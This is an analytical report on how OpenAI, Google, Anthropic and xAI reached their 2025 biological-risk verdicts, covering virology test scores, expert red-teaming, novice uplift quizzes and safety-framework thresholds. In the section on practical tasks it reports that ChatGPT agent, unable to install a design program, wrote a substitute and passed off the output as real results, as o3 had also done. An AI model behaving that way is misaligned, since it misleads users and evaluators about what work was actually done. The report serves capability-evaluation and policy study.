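Two of the human scores could no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, beat the human average on the virology questions. On the tacit knowledge questions, OpenAI had reported in April that every model it plotted except the small o3-mini beat the 80th-percentile expert. If passing these scores made a model High, several earlier models would be High as well.

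The tacit knowledge test deserves some weight because its questions were unpublished, so the models could not look up the answers. OpenAI wrote the questions with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and intended them to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience.

ChatGPT agent improved most clearly on the open-ended protocol questions. Each question describes a common published laboratory procedure containing a serious error, along with the result of following it, and the model has to explain how to fix the problem. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The agent scored higher than any other model in the comparison but below the median scientist.

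In April, though, o3 with web browsing had scored 43% on these questions, just above the median scientist. OpenAI published a lower score for o3 in July, after doing more to remove contamination, which occurs when a model finds answers online instead of working them out. The agent scored slightly higher than o3 did in July, but slightly lower than o3's original 43%. The July comparison is probably fairer, since looser conditions would also have helped the agent, but the gain was small enough for a change in test conditions to hide it.

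Zach Stein-Perlman concluded in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that the agent performed similarly to models like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous capability tests. OpenAI considers such scores a lower bound on ability, because better prompting or longer runs might raise them. This is a reason not to be reassured by a score just below an expert's, but it also applied to o3.

### What the agent could do that o3 could not

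The evidence of new abilities came from outside experts. OpenAI's biology assessment of o3 in April listed only the four tests above. For the agent, OpenAI added three exercises with specialists. The experts may therefore have found new abilities partly because OpenAI tested the agent more thoroughly than o3.

In one of these exercises, specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tested whether the agent could help design new weapons. They did not find significant uplift beyond existing resources. The exercise addressed a threshold above High, so it provides little evidence about whether the agent helps novices.

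SecureBio's exercise was more relevant. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of the agent through the ChatGPT website. OpenAI reported that they found it roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that gained little from finding and combining several sources, but more capable on tasks that gained a lot. They judged that the agent's ability to find and combine sources brought some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

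The best figures for this come from World-Class Biology, a set of extremely difficult questions that SecureBio wrote with highly experienced biologists. The testers chose ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended mainly on a thorough search of the literature. The answer might be in a single publication, for instance, or have to be pieced together from several. The agent answered four of the ten correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

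With only ten questions, luck is an unlikely but possible explanation for the result. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get four or more right in about one attempt out of twenty. The testers had also picked questions that suited the agent's strengths and on which o3 did badly. The result therefore shows an improvement on a particular kind of question, but not how much better the agent was overall.

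Another part of the exercise makes it less likely that selection alone produced the gain. SecureBio also chose 15 questions from its Virology Capabilities Test that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs. If the agent had only benefited from o3's bad luck on difficult questions, it should have answered some of these correctly too. It failed them but succeeded on ten easier control questions, so its advantage seems to have come from searching the literature.

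SecureBio could not test the agent as thoroughly as it had planned, because the product appeared to change while SecureBio was working through 20 questions from two unpublished tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and reasoning and began to answer after a single short step, often of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's. These results are a poor measure of the finished product, but they fit the idea that the agent's new ability depended on long searches.

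The agent's results on practical computer tasks were mixed. According to OpenAI, it scored perfectly in nearly every run of a task that involved designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique. It partly succeeded at a simulated task that involved obtaining a pathogen, where it avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In a third task, it could not install a biological design program, so it wrote a substitute and passed off the output as real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

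Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models and could handle several related requests at once, from background knowledge to practical help. The time saved could matter to a novice, who may not know which papers to look for or how their findings fit together.

How new this was depends on which earlier model the agent is compared with. SecureBio gave comparison scores only for o3, but deep research had been able to search and combine many sources since February. OpenAI reported that the agent found 68.9% of the answers on BrowseComp, a test of locating obscure information online, 17.4 percentage points more than deep research. This was a substantial improvement in something deep research could already do. Comparing the two on the biology questions would have shown how much of the gain was new in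 July.

OpenAI asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They gave it an average of about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the tasks they tried. They rated it about as good as an expert on questions that needed no action by the agent. Its work was weaker on tasks that required tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. This is some evidence against the idea that its new abilities as an agent made it dangerous, although SecureBio's finding concerned searching and combining sources more than operating software.

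The specialists saw "substantial potential" for uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience who were moving into biology from other fields. These users are more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the specialists thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who kept trying. The agent also made mistakes that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

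Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* weighed this evidence differently from Stein-Perlman, citing SecureBio's results as signs that the agent posed a greater risk than earlier models on certain tests. Both assessments fit the results, because Stein-Perlman was judging OpenAI's own tests, where the agent performed similarly to o3, while Transformer gave more attention to tasks that rewarded a long search.

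### The novice quiz

OpenAI also tested people with little biological training, as Anthropic had done for Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards to measure what the model could do, while OpenAI gave its participants a pre-release version of the product and reported the results as a test of safeguards.

OpenAI ran the study in two waves. In the first, experienced testers without a background in biosafety tried out the method. In the second, a contractor recruited people with training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology. Everyone spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a different biological threat. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, but the agent for only one. Graders gave partial credit for specificity and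 completeness.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threat | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | +5.8 points | 0.95 |
| Second threat | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.9 points | 0.99 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The uplift, expressed in the same way as Anthropic's results, was 1.13 on the first quiz and 0.98 on the second, compared with 2.53 for Opus 4. But Anthropic's participants had up to two days and faced no safeguards, so the gap does not show that Opus 4 was more dangerous.

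OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as Cohen's *d* of 0.6. This statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average with the agent − average without it) ÷ standard deviation.

By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The confidence intervals and group sizes imply a *d* of about 0.25 on the first quiz and close to zero on the second. A *d* of 0.6 would have meant a gain of roughly 14 points on the first quiz and 16 on the second.

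OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6, so the reported p-values are easy to misread as tests of whether it had any effect at all. The test was demanding for groups of this size. To pass at the usual 5% level, the agent would have had to raise scores by about 22 points on the first quiz and 26 on the second. Even if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, the agent would have passed only about one time in twenty, so failing the test is weak evidence by itself.

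The p-values are informative because they are so close to 1. If the true effect had been 0.6, only about 5% of similar studies would have found an effect as small as the one on the first quiz, and about 1% would have found one as small as on the second. OpenAI therefore had good reason to conclude that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting, but the study could not exclude a smaller one. On the first quiz, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

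Later in the card, OpenAI went further and wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". It cited this as support for its view that there was little risk of dangerous information leaking piece by piece. A one-hour quiz is poor evidence for that view, because in OpenAI's own account of the threat, an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

The averages may also hide differences between participants. On the first quiz, individual scores were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it. Some people may have benefited a lot while others lost time on refusals, although differences between the groups could also explain the wider spread. An average effect near zero would be less reassuring if a few determined people did much better with the agent.

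The quiz does not contradict the High verdict either. If the model could have helped but refused, or if a monitoring system blocked its answers, participants would have had to rely on ordinary search and would have scored about the same as without the model. They would also have scored about the same if the model had nothing useful to offer. OpenAI would have needed a third group using the helpful-only version to separate these explanations, and it reported no such group. The study is therefore better evidence about the product with its safeguards than about the ability that the verdict concerned.

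In the change log of its April framework, OpenAI had called this way of judging safeguards, rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards, a "flawed approach" and promised to assess each safeguard more thoroughly. The agent's card also includes separate tests of the safeguards, so the quiz was only part of the case for releasing the model.

### Uncertain cases in OpenAI's policy

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's had no written rule for models that the company could not clear, either in the version in force when it released ChatGPT agent or in the previous version.

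The earlier version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), called its own risk levels "speculative" and committed the company to testing for the worst known case. It restricted deployment of models that reached High, "or are forecasted to reach" it, until safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to Medium. But it also required the safeguards to be ready "by the time we hit" High, so it is unclear whether a forecast alone could have stopped a release.

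In the April 2025 version, a forecast only obliges OpenAI to begin work on safeguards. The decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold starts with the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff who review the test results and make a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI lists three possible outcomes:

- The group finds that the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards.
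- It finds that the model has not crossed it. The group may conclude this if the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds.
- It asks for deeper research because it needs more evidence.

None of these covers a model that might have crossed the threshold when further research has not settled whether it has. The list is not exhaustive, so the group could recommend treating the agent as High, and it did, but the policy did not clearly require that. OpenAI therefore described its position accurately when it wrote that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

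OpenAI also changed the definition of High in April. In the 2023 version, a model could reach High either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by enabling anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a known or new one. The April version dropped the expert criterion, limited the novice criterion to known threats and added the comparison with the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline makes High easier to reach as ordinary search tools improve, because all progress since 2021 counts toward the threshold.

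The new wording cannot explain why o3 and the agent received different verdicts, though, because OpenAI judged both under the April version. The company stated that o3 did "not reach the High threshold", even though its tests showed models on the cusp. It acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent was dangerous, but applied the safeguards anyway. If the burden of proof shifted at OpenAI between April and July, the change was in how the company applied the text, which stayed the same.

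SecureBio's findings partly justify the difference, since they gave OpenAI a specific reason to be less sure about the agent. They do not show that o3 was safely below the threshold, and OpenAI's description of o3 as on the cusp suggests that it never had much margin. Under Anthropic's rule, a model has to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold to avoid the stronger protections. A model on the cusp would have had difficulty meeting that standard, so the same rule at OpenAI might well have led to a precautionary verdict in April or even February.

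The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, welcomed the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* listed OpenAI's willingness to classify the agent as High without definitive evidence among the practices other developers could copy. OpenAI has kept the same wording for later models, and in its 2026 *GPT-5.6 August update* it was still "treating" its new releases as High in biology.

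## Google's early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

Google's policy sets two thresholds for CBRN weapons: a lower alert threshold, which serves as an early warning, and a higher critical capability level. Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold. Google left open whether the model had also reached the critical capability level, so this was a different kind of verdict from Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

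### The two-stage rule

The procedure in force that August comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in the version of 4 February:

1. Google regularly runs "early warning evaluations" on its most powerful models, and also tests any of them that may be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors.
2. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan.
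3. The plan usually includes safeguards. For a model still far from the critical level it may consist only of further tests, and if the available safeguards are inadequate Google may put the release on hold.
4. If a model has reached the critical level, Google may release it to the general public only after a governance body accepts a *safety case*, an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level.

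To give early warning, Google sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report of 17 June. A model that stays under an alert threshold should therefore be unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular tests. This depends on capabilities rising without large jumps, an assumption that Google defends in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). But the assumption concerns progress relative to computation, research effort and data, not time, so a burst of spending could still carry a model across the whole gap between the alert threshold and the critical level before it is tested again. Google may move an alert threshold if progress is too fast for the gap, but outsiders cannot check how wide the gap is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review from December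 2025, found that Google gave no quantified safety margin or level of confidence.

The alert rule predates the 2025 verdicts. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, provided for early warning tests with a "pass" condition and a safety buffer. Google aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data, algorithms and computing power. It wanted the warning to come at least one such interval before a model reached the critical level.

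In February 2025 Google rewrote the critical level. The 2024 version covered models that significantly enabled a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Its replacement, CBRN Uplift Level 1, also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes it easier to reach. But it requires a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event, while the old wording mentioned only "severe harm". Google judged both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think under the new wording, so the revision cannot explain their different verdicts.

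### What Google claimed

In the Deep Think model card, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to be at the alert threshold. The card's results table lists whether the model had reached each critical level, and the entry for CBRN Uplift Level 1 is "More evaluation needed". In a later section on safeguards, Google said it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached that level.

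Google's cybersecurity results show that a model can cross the alert threshold without raising serious doubt about whether it has reached the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in June, and Deep Think was still above it in August. Both times Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, because it struggled with the hardest challenges. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. But in the CBRN case, it also acknowledged doubt about whether Deep Think had reached the critical level.

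That doubt came sooner than Google had expected. In June, it had forecast that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach a critical level outside cybersecurity. Deep Think followed 45 days later. The same model triggered both the alert and the doubt about the critical level, so the early warning gave no time to prepare. Deep Think may have been an unusually large step, the buffer may have been narrower than Google believed, or Google may have been unable to tell precisely where the critical level lay. The last explanation looks most likely, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the level.

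Press coverage blurred the distinction between the two thresholds. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", but Google was sure only that it had reached the alert threshold.

### The evidence in June and August

Google published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June and for Deep Think in August, using mostly the same tests.

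| Evidence on CBRN | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | Deep Think, August | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six multiple-choice tests | "Statistically" higher scores than earlier Gemini models | Higher scores than earlier Gemini models | Expert scores, alert score |
| Open-ended questions that experts assessed | Often detailed and accurate | Often more detailed, sometimes more accurate | Questions, grades |
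| Expert red-teaming | None reported | "Substantial" uplift in some stages | Estimates of success and time saved |
| Outside testers | Steps too broad to enable an attacker | Sometimes actionable, with some errors | Grades |
| Alert threshold | Not crossed | Crossed | Where it lies |
| Critical level | Not reached | Undecided | Attack scenarios |

The six multiple-choice tests were an early, single-answer version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry sets of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public collection of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Google ran each test 100 times with the answers in different orders and charted the average scores. It considers the knowledge tested necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so the tests can only help to rule out danger.

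In June, Google had charted Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only beside those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test. Deep Think therefore scored higher on tests where Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had cleared, was already at about expert level.

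Reed and colleagues also compared the companies' reporting with a checklist of what outsiders need to know. Google fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any single test, while Anthropic met up to 11 of 23 for Opus 4. But Google gave confidence intervals for its virology scores, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Lab Watch complained that Google had not said whether it thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than a human expert or safe despite being stronger, or what result would have changed its mind.

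Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its answers to open-ended questions, each covering one step of a longer process. Experts assessed the answers in the biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Google said the model had accurate and detailed technical knowledge and gave "incremental uplift" over a web search. But it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", the difficult steps on which an attack depends, so Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

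In August Google reported almost the same limitation as in June, in almost the same words. Some of Deep Think's answers were more precise and realistic, but the model still did not consistently or completely help with all the key bottlenecks. Google had treated this limitation as decisive in June, but no longer did six weeks later. Taken alone, this would be good evidence that Google had become more cautious when in doubt.

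However, Google also had a new kind of evidence. It asked eight internal and seven external experts to examine specific attack scenarios end to end, from the position of a low-resourced actor. They judged that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google named this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. It reported no such exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the experts might have judged the older model similarly. OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT agent with o3 has the same weakness.

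Substantial uplift in some parts of an attack can mean a small or a large increase in the overall danger, because an attack fails if any necessary stage fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has three stages and that someone's chances of completing them are 80%, 50% and 2%. The chance of completing all three is

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.8%.

A model that makes the two easier stages certain to succeed raises the overall chance of success to 2%, a 2.5-fold uplift and the most that help with those stages can achieve. A model that only improves the hard stage, from 2% to 20%, raises the overall chance to 8%, a tenfold uplift.

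Google asked its experts to estimate how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time the attacker would save. Those figures would help most here, but Google published neither. It disclosed only that estimates of the chance of success without the model varied. Google reasonably withheld its attack scenarios to prevent misuse, but it could have published an average estimate of uplift without revealing them. The same model card gives exact results for cybersecurity, including that the model solved 3 of 13 hard challenges in one set.

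The outside testers' results were less alarming. In June, experts in biology, chemistry and logistics had acted as attackers and used an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to write plans, which Google's testers graded for feasibility. They found the model's steps too broad to enable an attacker. Interim results for Deep Think showed better planning and some actionable detail, but also inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice, which are a particular obstacle for novices. Google summarized this as some increase in capability with some of the same limitations.

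Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the changed verdict came from Google's higher scores and how much came from the new exercise it added. Google's own descriptions of the model's advance differ. It justified a full round of tests by "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet wrote of the CBRN results that the model "continues the trend of increased model capabilities".

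### The effect of extra computation

Deep Think belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the training data for both end in January 2025. It differs mainly in how it works on an answer. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), Google's launch post, says the model takes longer to think and generates many ideas in parallel, which it can then revise and combine. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

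Google did not attribute the CBRN result to the model's extra computation, and it never specified which "exceptional differences" it meant. It had also given Deep Think further training in multi-step reasoning, so a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro could not isolate the effect of computation. That would have required asking one model the same biology questions with different amounts of thinking time, and Google reported no such test.

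Whether Deep Think's abilities were new depends partly on what caused the improvement. If computation explains it, a patient user of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have obtained part of the improvement by asking many times and combining the best answers. Google had similarly found in June that users could already get many of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ideas from Gemini 2.0 with one or more prompts. But a novice may be unable to recognise the best answer, and a model that selects it would then offer help that repeated questions could not.

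### How far the three companies agreed

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* counts Google among the companies that had begun saying their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Google's statement that it could not rule out the critical level supports that description, and so does its conduct before launch, when its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case for Deep Think. The framework requires that step only for models at the critical level.

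Google's claim was weaker, though. Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the protections meant for a dangerous model because they could not rule out that their model was dangerous. Google's only definite finding was that Deep Think had crossed a threshold that Google had deliberately set below the dangerous level. A model can cross such a threshold through steady gains in capability, without any change in the burden of proof. The alert fits that explanation, as far as anyone can judge without knowing where the threshold was.

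Google's doubt about whether the model had reached the critical level is closer to the other two verdicts, and the alert rule does not account for it. Like OpenAI's policy, the February framework had no explicit rule for a model that might have reached the level. Google could have kept testing and added the safeguards later, at least if it judged the model still far from the level. Instead, it treated the uncertainty as a reason for precaution.

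The agreement between the companies is also less independent than it looks, because all three used versions of SecureBio's virology test. Its results had stopped being reassuring before the verdicts, so each company had to rely more on expert judgment or trials with people. Like the other two companies, Google had run short of reassuring evidence, but it had not found that its model had become dangerous.

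## OpenAI's o3: expert-level virology scores without a precautionary verdict

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and placed it below its High threshold. The following week, researchers reported that o3 had outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Three months later, under the same written policy, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although the agent's score on the company's own version of that test was similar to o3's and no higher.

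### How the test works

SecureBio built the VCT with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. According to Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, a typical question describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely problem. The researchers wanted questions that a web search would not answer, including some that depend on reading images or on knowledge colleagues pass on in person.

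According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published with a later model, 172 of the test's 279 questions require images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows skill with laboratory problems that matter for biological risk, but does not show that a model could guide someone through an attack.

SecureBio can present each question in three formats. The test-taker may pick a single correct answer, select all the correct statements from a list, or write a free answer that a grader marks against a rubric. According to Epoch AI, SecureBio recommends the list format and used it for the human scores. In that format, an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one, and models score lower on it than on the other two.

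All-or-nothing marking lowers scores and makes differences look large. Suppose each question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then *q*⁵. Guessing gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An accuracy of 74% per statement gives a score of 22%, and 85% gives 44%. On these assumptions, a model could score twice as high as an expert by being moderately better at judging each statement.

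Epoch AI considered the VCT much more informative about real biological risk than the other two public tests developers commonly used, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It thought the claim that models could help amateurs was more credible if they beat experts on such a difficult practical test, but it remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any test in this format.

### The April 2025 result

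The virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The researchers also compared o3 with individual virologists on questions from each person's speciality. It outperformed 94% of them, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting essay that quotes the study.

Epoch AI pointed out that the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. Some virologists may have lost marks because they disagreed with the question writers, so their average of 22.1% does not mean that they were poor at their jobs.

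Other models had passed the experts before o3. Bryce Cai, who works on SecureBio's tests, said in a talk (Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*) that GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, and the October version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), scored 33.6%. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that Claude had gone from below the level of world-class virologists to "comfortably exceeding" it within a year. The latest model in that comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

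Anthropic nevertheless kept all these Claude models at ASL-2. For almost a year before the first precautionary verdict in May 2025, developers had been clearing models that outscored expert virologists.

### OpenAI's reasons for clearing o3

In the o3 system card, OpenAI wrote that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that this risk was limited because they already know the field well. The High threshold concerns help for novices, and OpenAI wrote only that its models were "on the cusp" of providing it.

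OpenAI may not have treated o3 as High because the model fell short of the expert consensus score on the open-ended protocol questions and the tacit knowledge questions. But OpenAI did not say that these scores decided the matter, and it still treated ChatGPT agent as High in July, when that model also fell short on both. The results on the long written questions were less reassuring. OpenAI noted that this test was nearing saturation and that versions of o3 without refusals seemed able to bring together information on all five stages of creating a threat.

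o3 looked less exceptional on OpenAI's version of the virology test than on the researchers' version. OpenAI used the easier single-answer format, in which even GPT-4o had beaten the human average, so beating that average did not distinguish o3 from models that nobody had treated as dangerous.

OpenAI had also given government testing institutes in the United States and Britain early access to examine o3's biological capabilities. Its section on outside assessments summarises other organisations' work on autonomy, deception and cybersecurity, but includes no biological findings from the institutes.

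Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 did not provide meaningful uplift, given that the model had outperformed 94% of the virologists. He thought the company had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3 or its other earlier models. His objection does not establish that o3 was dangerous, but the o3 card contains no good answer to it.

Anthropic had faced the same difficulty with 3.7 Sonnet and explained its reasoning. It acknowledged that the model beat experts on the VCT, but concluded from its planning trial and expert red-teaming that it could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. Outsiders may find this evidence thin, but they can see why the company gave the virology score so little weight.

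Because o3 was classified below High, OpenAI could release it without the formal report on safeguards that its framework requires for High models. The company had added biological safeguards to o3 anyway, so the two verdicts differed more in what OpenAI had to demonstrate before release than in the protections users encountered.

### The comparison with ChatGPT agent

Virology scores don't explain why OpenAI gave o3 and ChatGPT agent different verdicts. Access to tools alone doesn't explain it either, because o3 could already browse the web, run code and analyse images. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, browsing raised the o3 release candidate's score by 7%. SecureBio's testers found that the agent's advantage was in longer searches that combined many sources.

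The VCT would probably miss that advantage. Cai called the test limited because it covers only "single-turn conversations", in which a model answers a single question. Two models could get the same score even if one were far more useful to a person who kept returning with new problems over several weeks. This is the best defence of OpenAI's different verdicts, although it rests on SecureBio's small exercise with the agent.

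The argument that test scores do not measure real-world help could also reasonably justify OpenAI's decision in April not to rate o3 High on the basis of a virology quiz, but it gives no reason to clear the model. If a high score reveals so little, OpenAI needed other evidence that o3 could not help a novice, and the o3 card contains no trial with novices and no findings from expert red-teaming for biology.

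OpenAI's argument that small gains add up is also consistent with different verdicts on two similar models, but it does not explain why OpenAI placed the threshold between these two.

Stein-Perlman agreed with OpenAI that the agent might meaningfully help novices. He thought the July verdict was right but the April verdict was too lenient, because the same doubt had applied to o3.

### Other models with high scores

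Scores and verdicts were loosely connected at other companies too. The figures below come from Chow's report, two model cards by xAI (the maker of the Grok models), and *Biological weapons development* on TakeoverBench, a website that collects published scores.

| Model | VCT score | Questions | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), October 2024 | 33.6% | Full test | ASL-2 |
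| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 37.6% | Full test | Below the critical level |
| o3, April 2025 | 43.8% | Full test | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 43% | Not specified | ASL-3 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 60% and 71% | Text only | "Low risk", with filters |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 54.5% | Text only | "Low risk", with filters |

Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 are the closest match, with almost identical virology scores, but Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that the Claude Opus 4 family were the only models for which it could not rule out meaningful uplift. Anthropic's original verdict on Opus 4 was based mainly on the planning trial, so similar virology scores need not have led Anthropic and OpenAI to the same decision.

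Grok 4 had the highest scores and the most unusual verdict. On 17 July, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Nolan (2025) criticised the release in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI published the results five weeks later in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). With safeguards removed, the version for software developers scored 60% on the VCT and the public version scored 71%. On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they scored 47% and 44% respectively, above the experts' 38.4%.

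xAI used only the questions without images but compared the results with the experts' 22.1% on the full test. This mismatch hardly affects the comparison with people, because experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It matters more for the comparison with o3, whose 43.8% includes the questions with images. Grok 4's lead over o3 may therefore be smaller than it looks.

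xAI called Grok 4's performance "superhuman" and named expert-level biology as its area of highest concern. It added filters against help with biological weapons and concluded that, with its safeguards, the model posed a low overall risk. xAI did not say that Grok 4 might have crossed a capability threshold, or that it was acting because it could not rule this out, although Stein-Perlman grouped its announcement with those of the other three companies.

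The companies disagree partly because they rated different things. Anthropic and OpenAI classified what their models could do without safeguards, while xAI's "low risk" described the product with its filters in place. The same model could therefore be High by OpenAI's method and low-risk by xAI's. xAI took the same approach in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) for a cheaper model, which also scored more than twice as high as the experts.

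Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be an especially useful comparison because their developers cannot rely on filters in their own products. Epoch AI found no published biological risk tests from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral by June 2025. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details. Without published scores, the lack of precautionary verdicts from these developers does not show whether their models were less capable than o3.

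### Whether experts saw it coming

The scores did not determine the verdicts, but they could still have been new information. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, because they asked for forecasts before o3's result was available.

A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The researchers asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI models reached certain milestones. One milestone was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, which is harder than beating the average expert.

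The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model reached the virology milestone. The additional 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The generalists' median estimate rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*.

Most participants did not expect the milestone until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that o3 had already reached it in April 2025. A second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably been reached as well.

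o3's score was a big surprise given these forecasts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Chow that models had previously had much theoretical knowledge but little practical knowledge, and were now gaining "a concerning amount" of the practical kind. This is good evidence that the 2025 test results contained something new. However, OpenAI cleared o3 despite the surprising score. The score may have made the company more cautious later, but OpenAI's stated reason in July was the agent's own improvement over earlier models.

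People who had followed the scores closely had less reason for surprise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 6.7 percentage points in the four months between its two versions, or about 1.7 points a month. At that rate, a leading model would have reached

33.6 + 6 × (6.7 ÷ 4) ≈ 43.7%

by April 2025, six months later. o3 scored 43.8%. The close agreement is partly luck, since two scores make a poor trend and o3 came from a different company. Still, a steady rise was enough to produce a result that most of the surveyed experts had placed in the next decade. The forecasts show that the experts underestimated the pace of progress, but not that progress had suddenly accelerated.

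The survey also doesn't prove that the risk had risen to 1.5% once o3 reached the milestone, because the experts were imagining an event that most of them considered years away. When it happened so early, they could have concluded either that the danger was greater than they had thought or that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had assumed.

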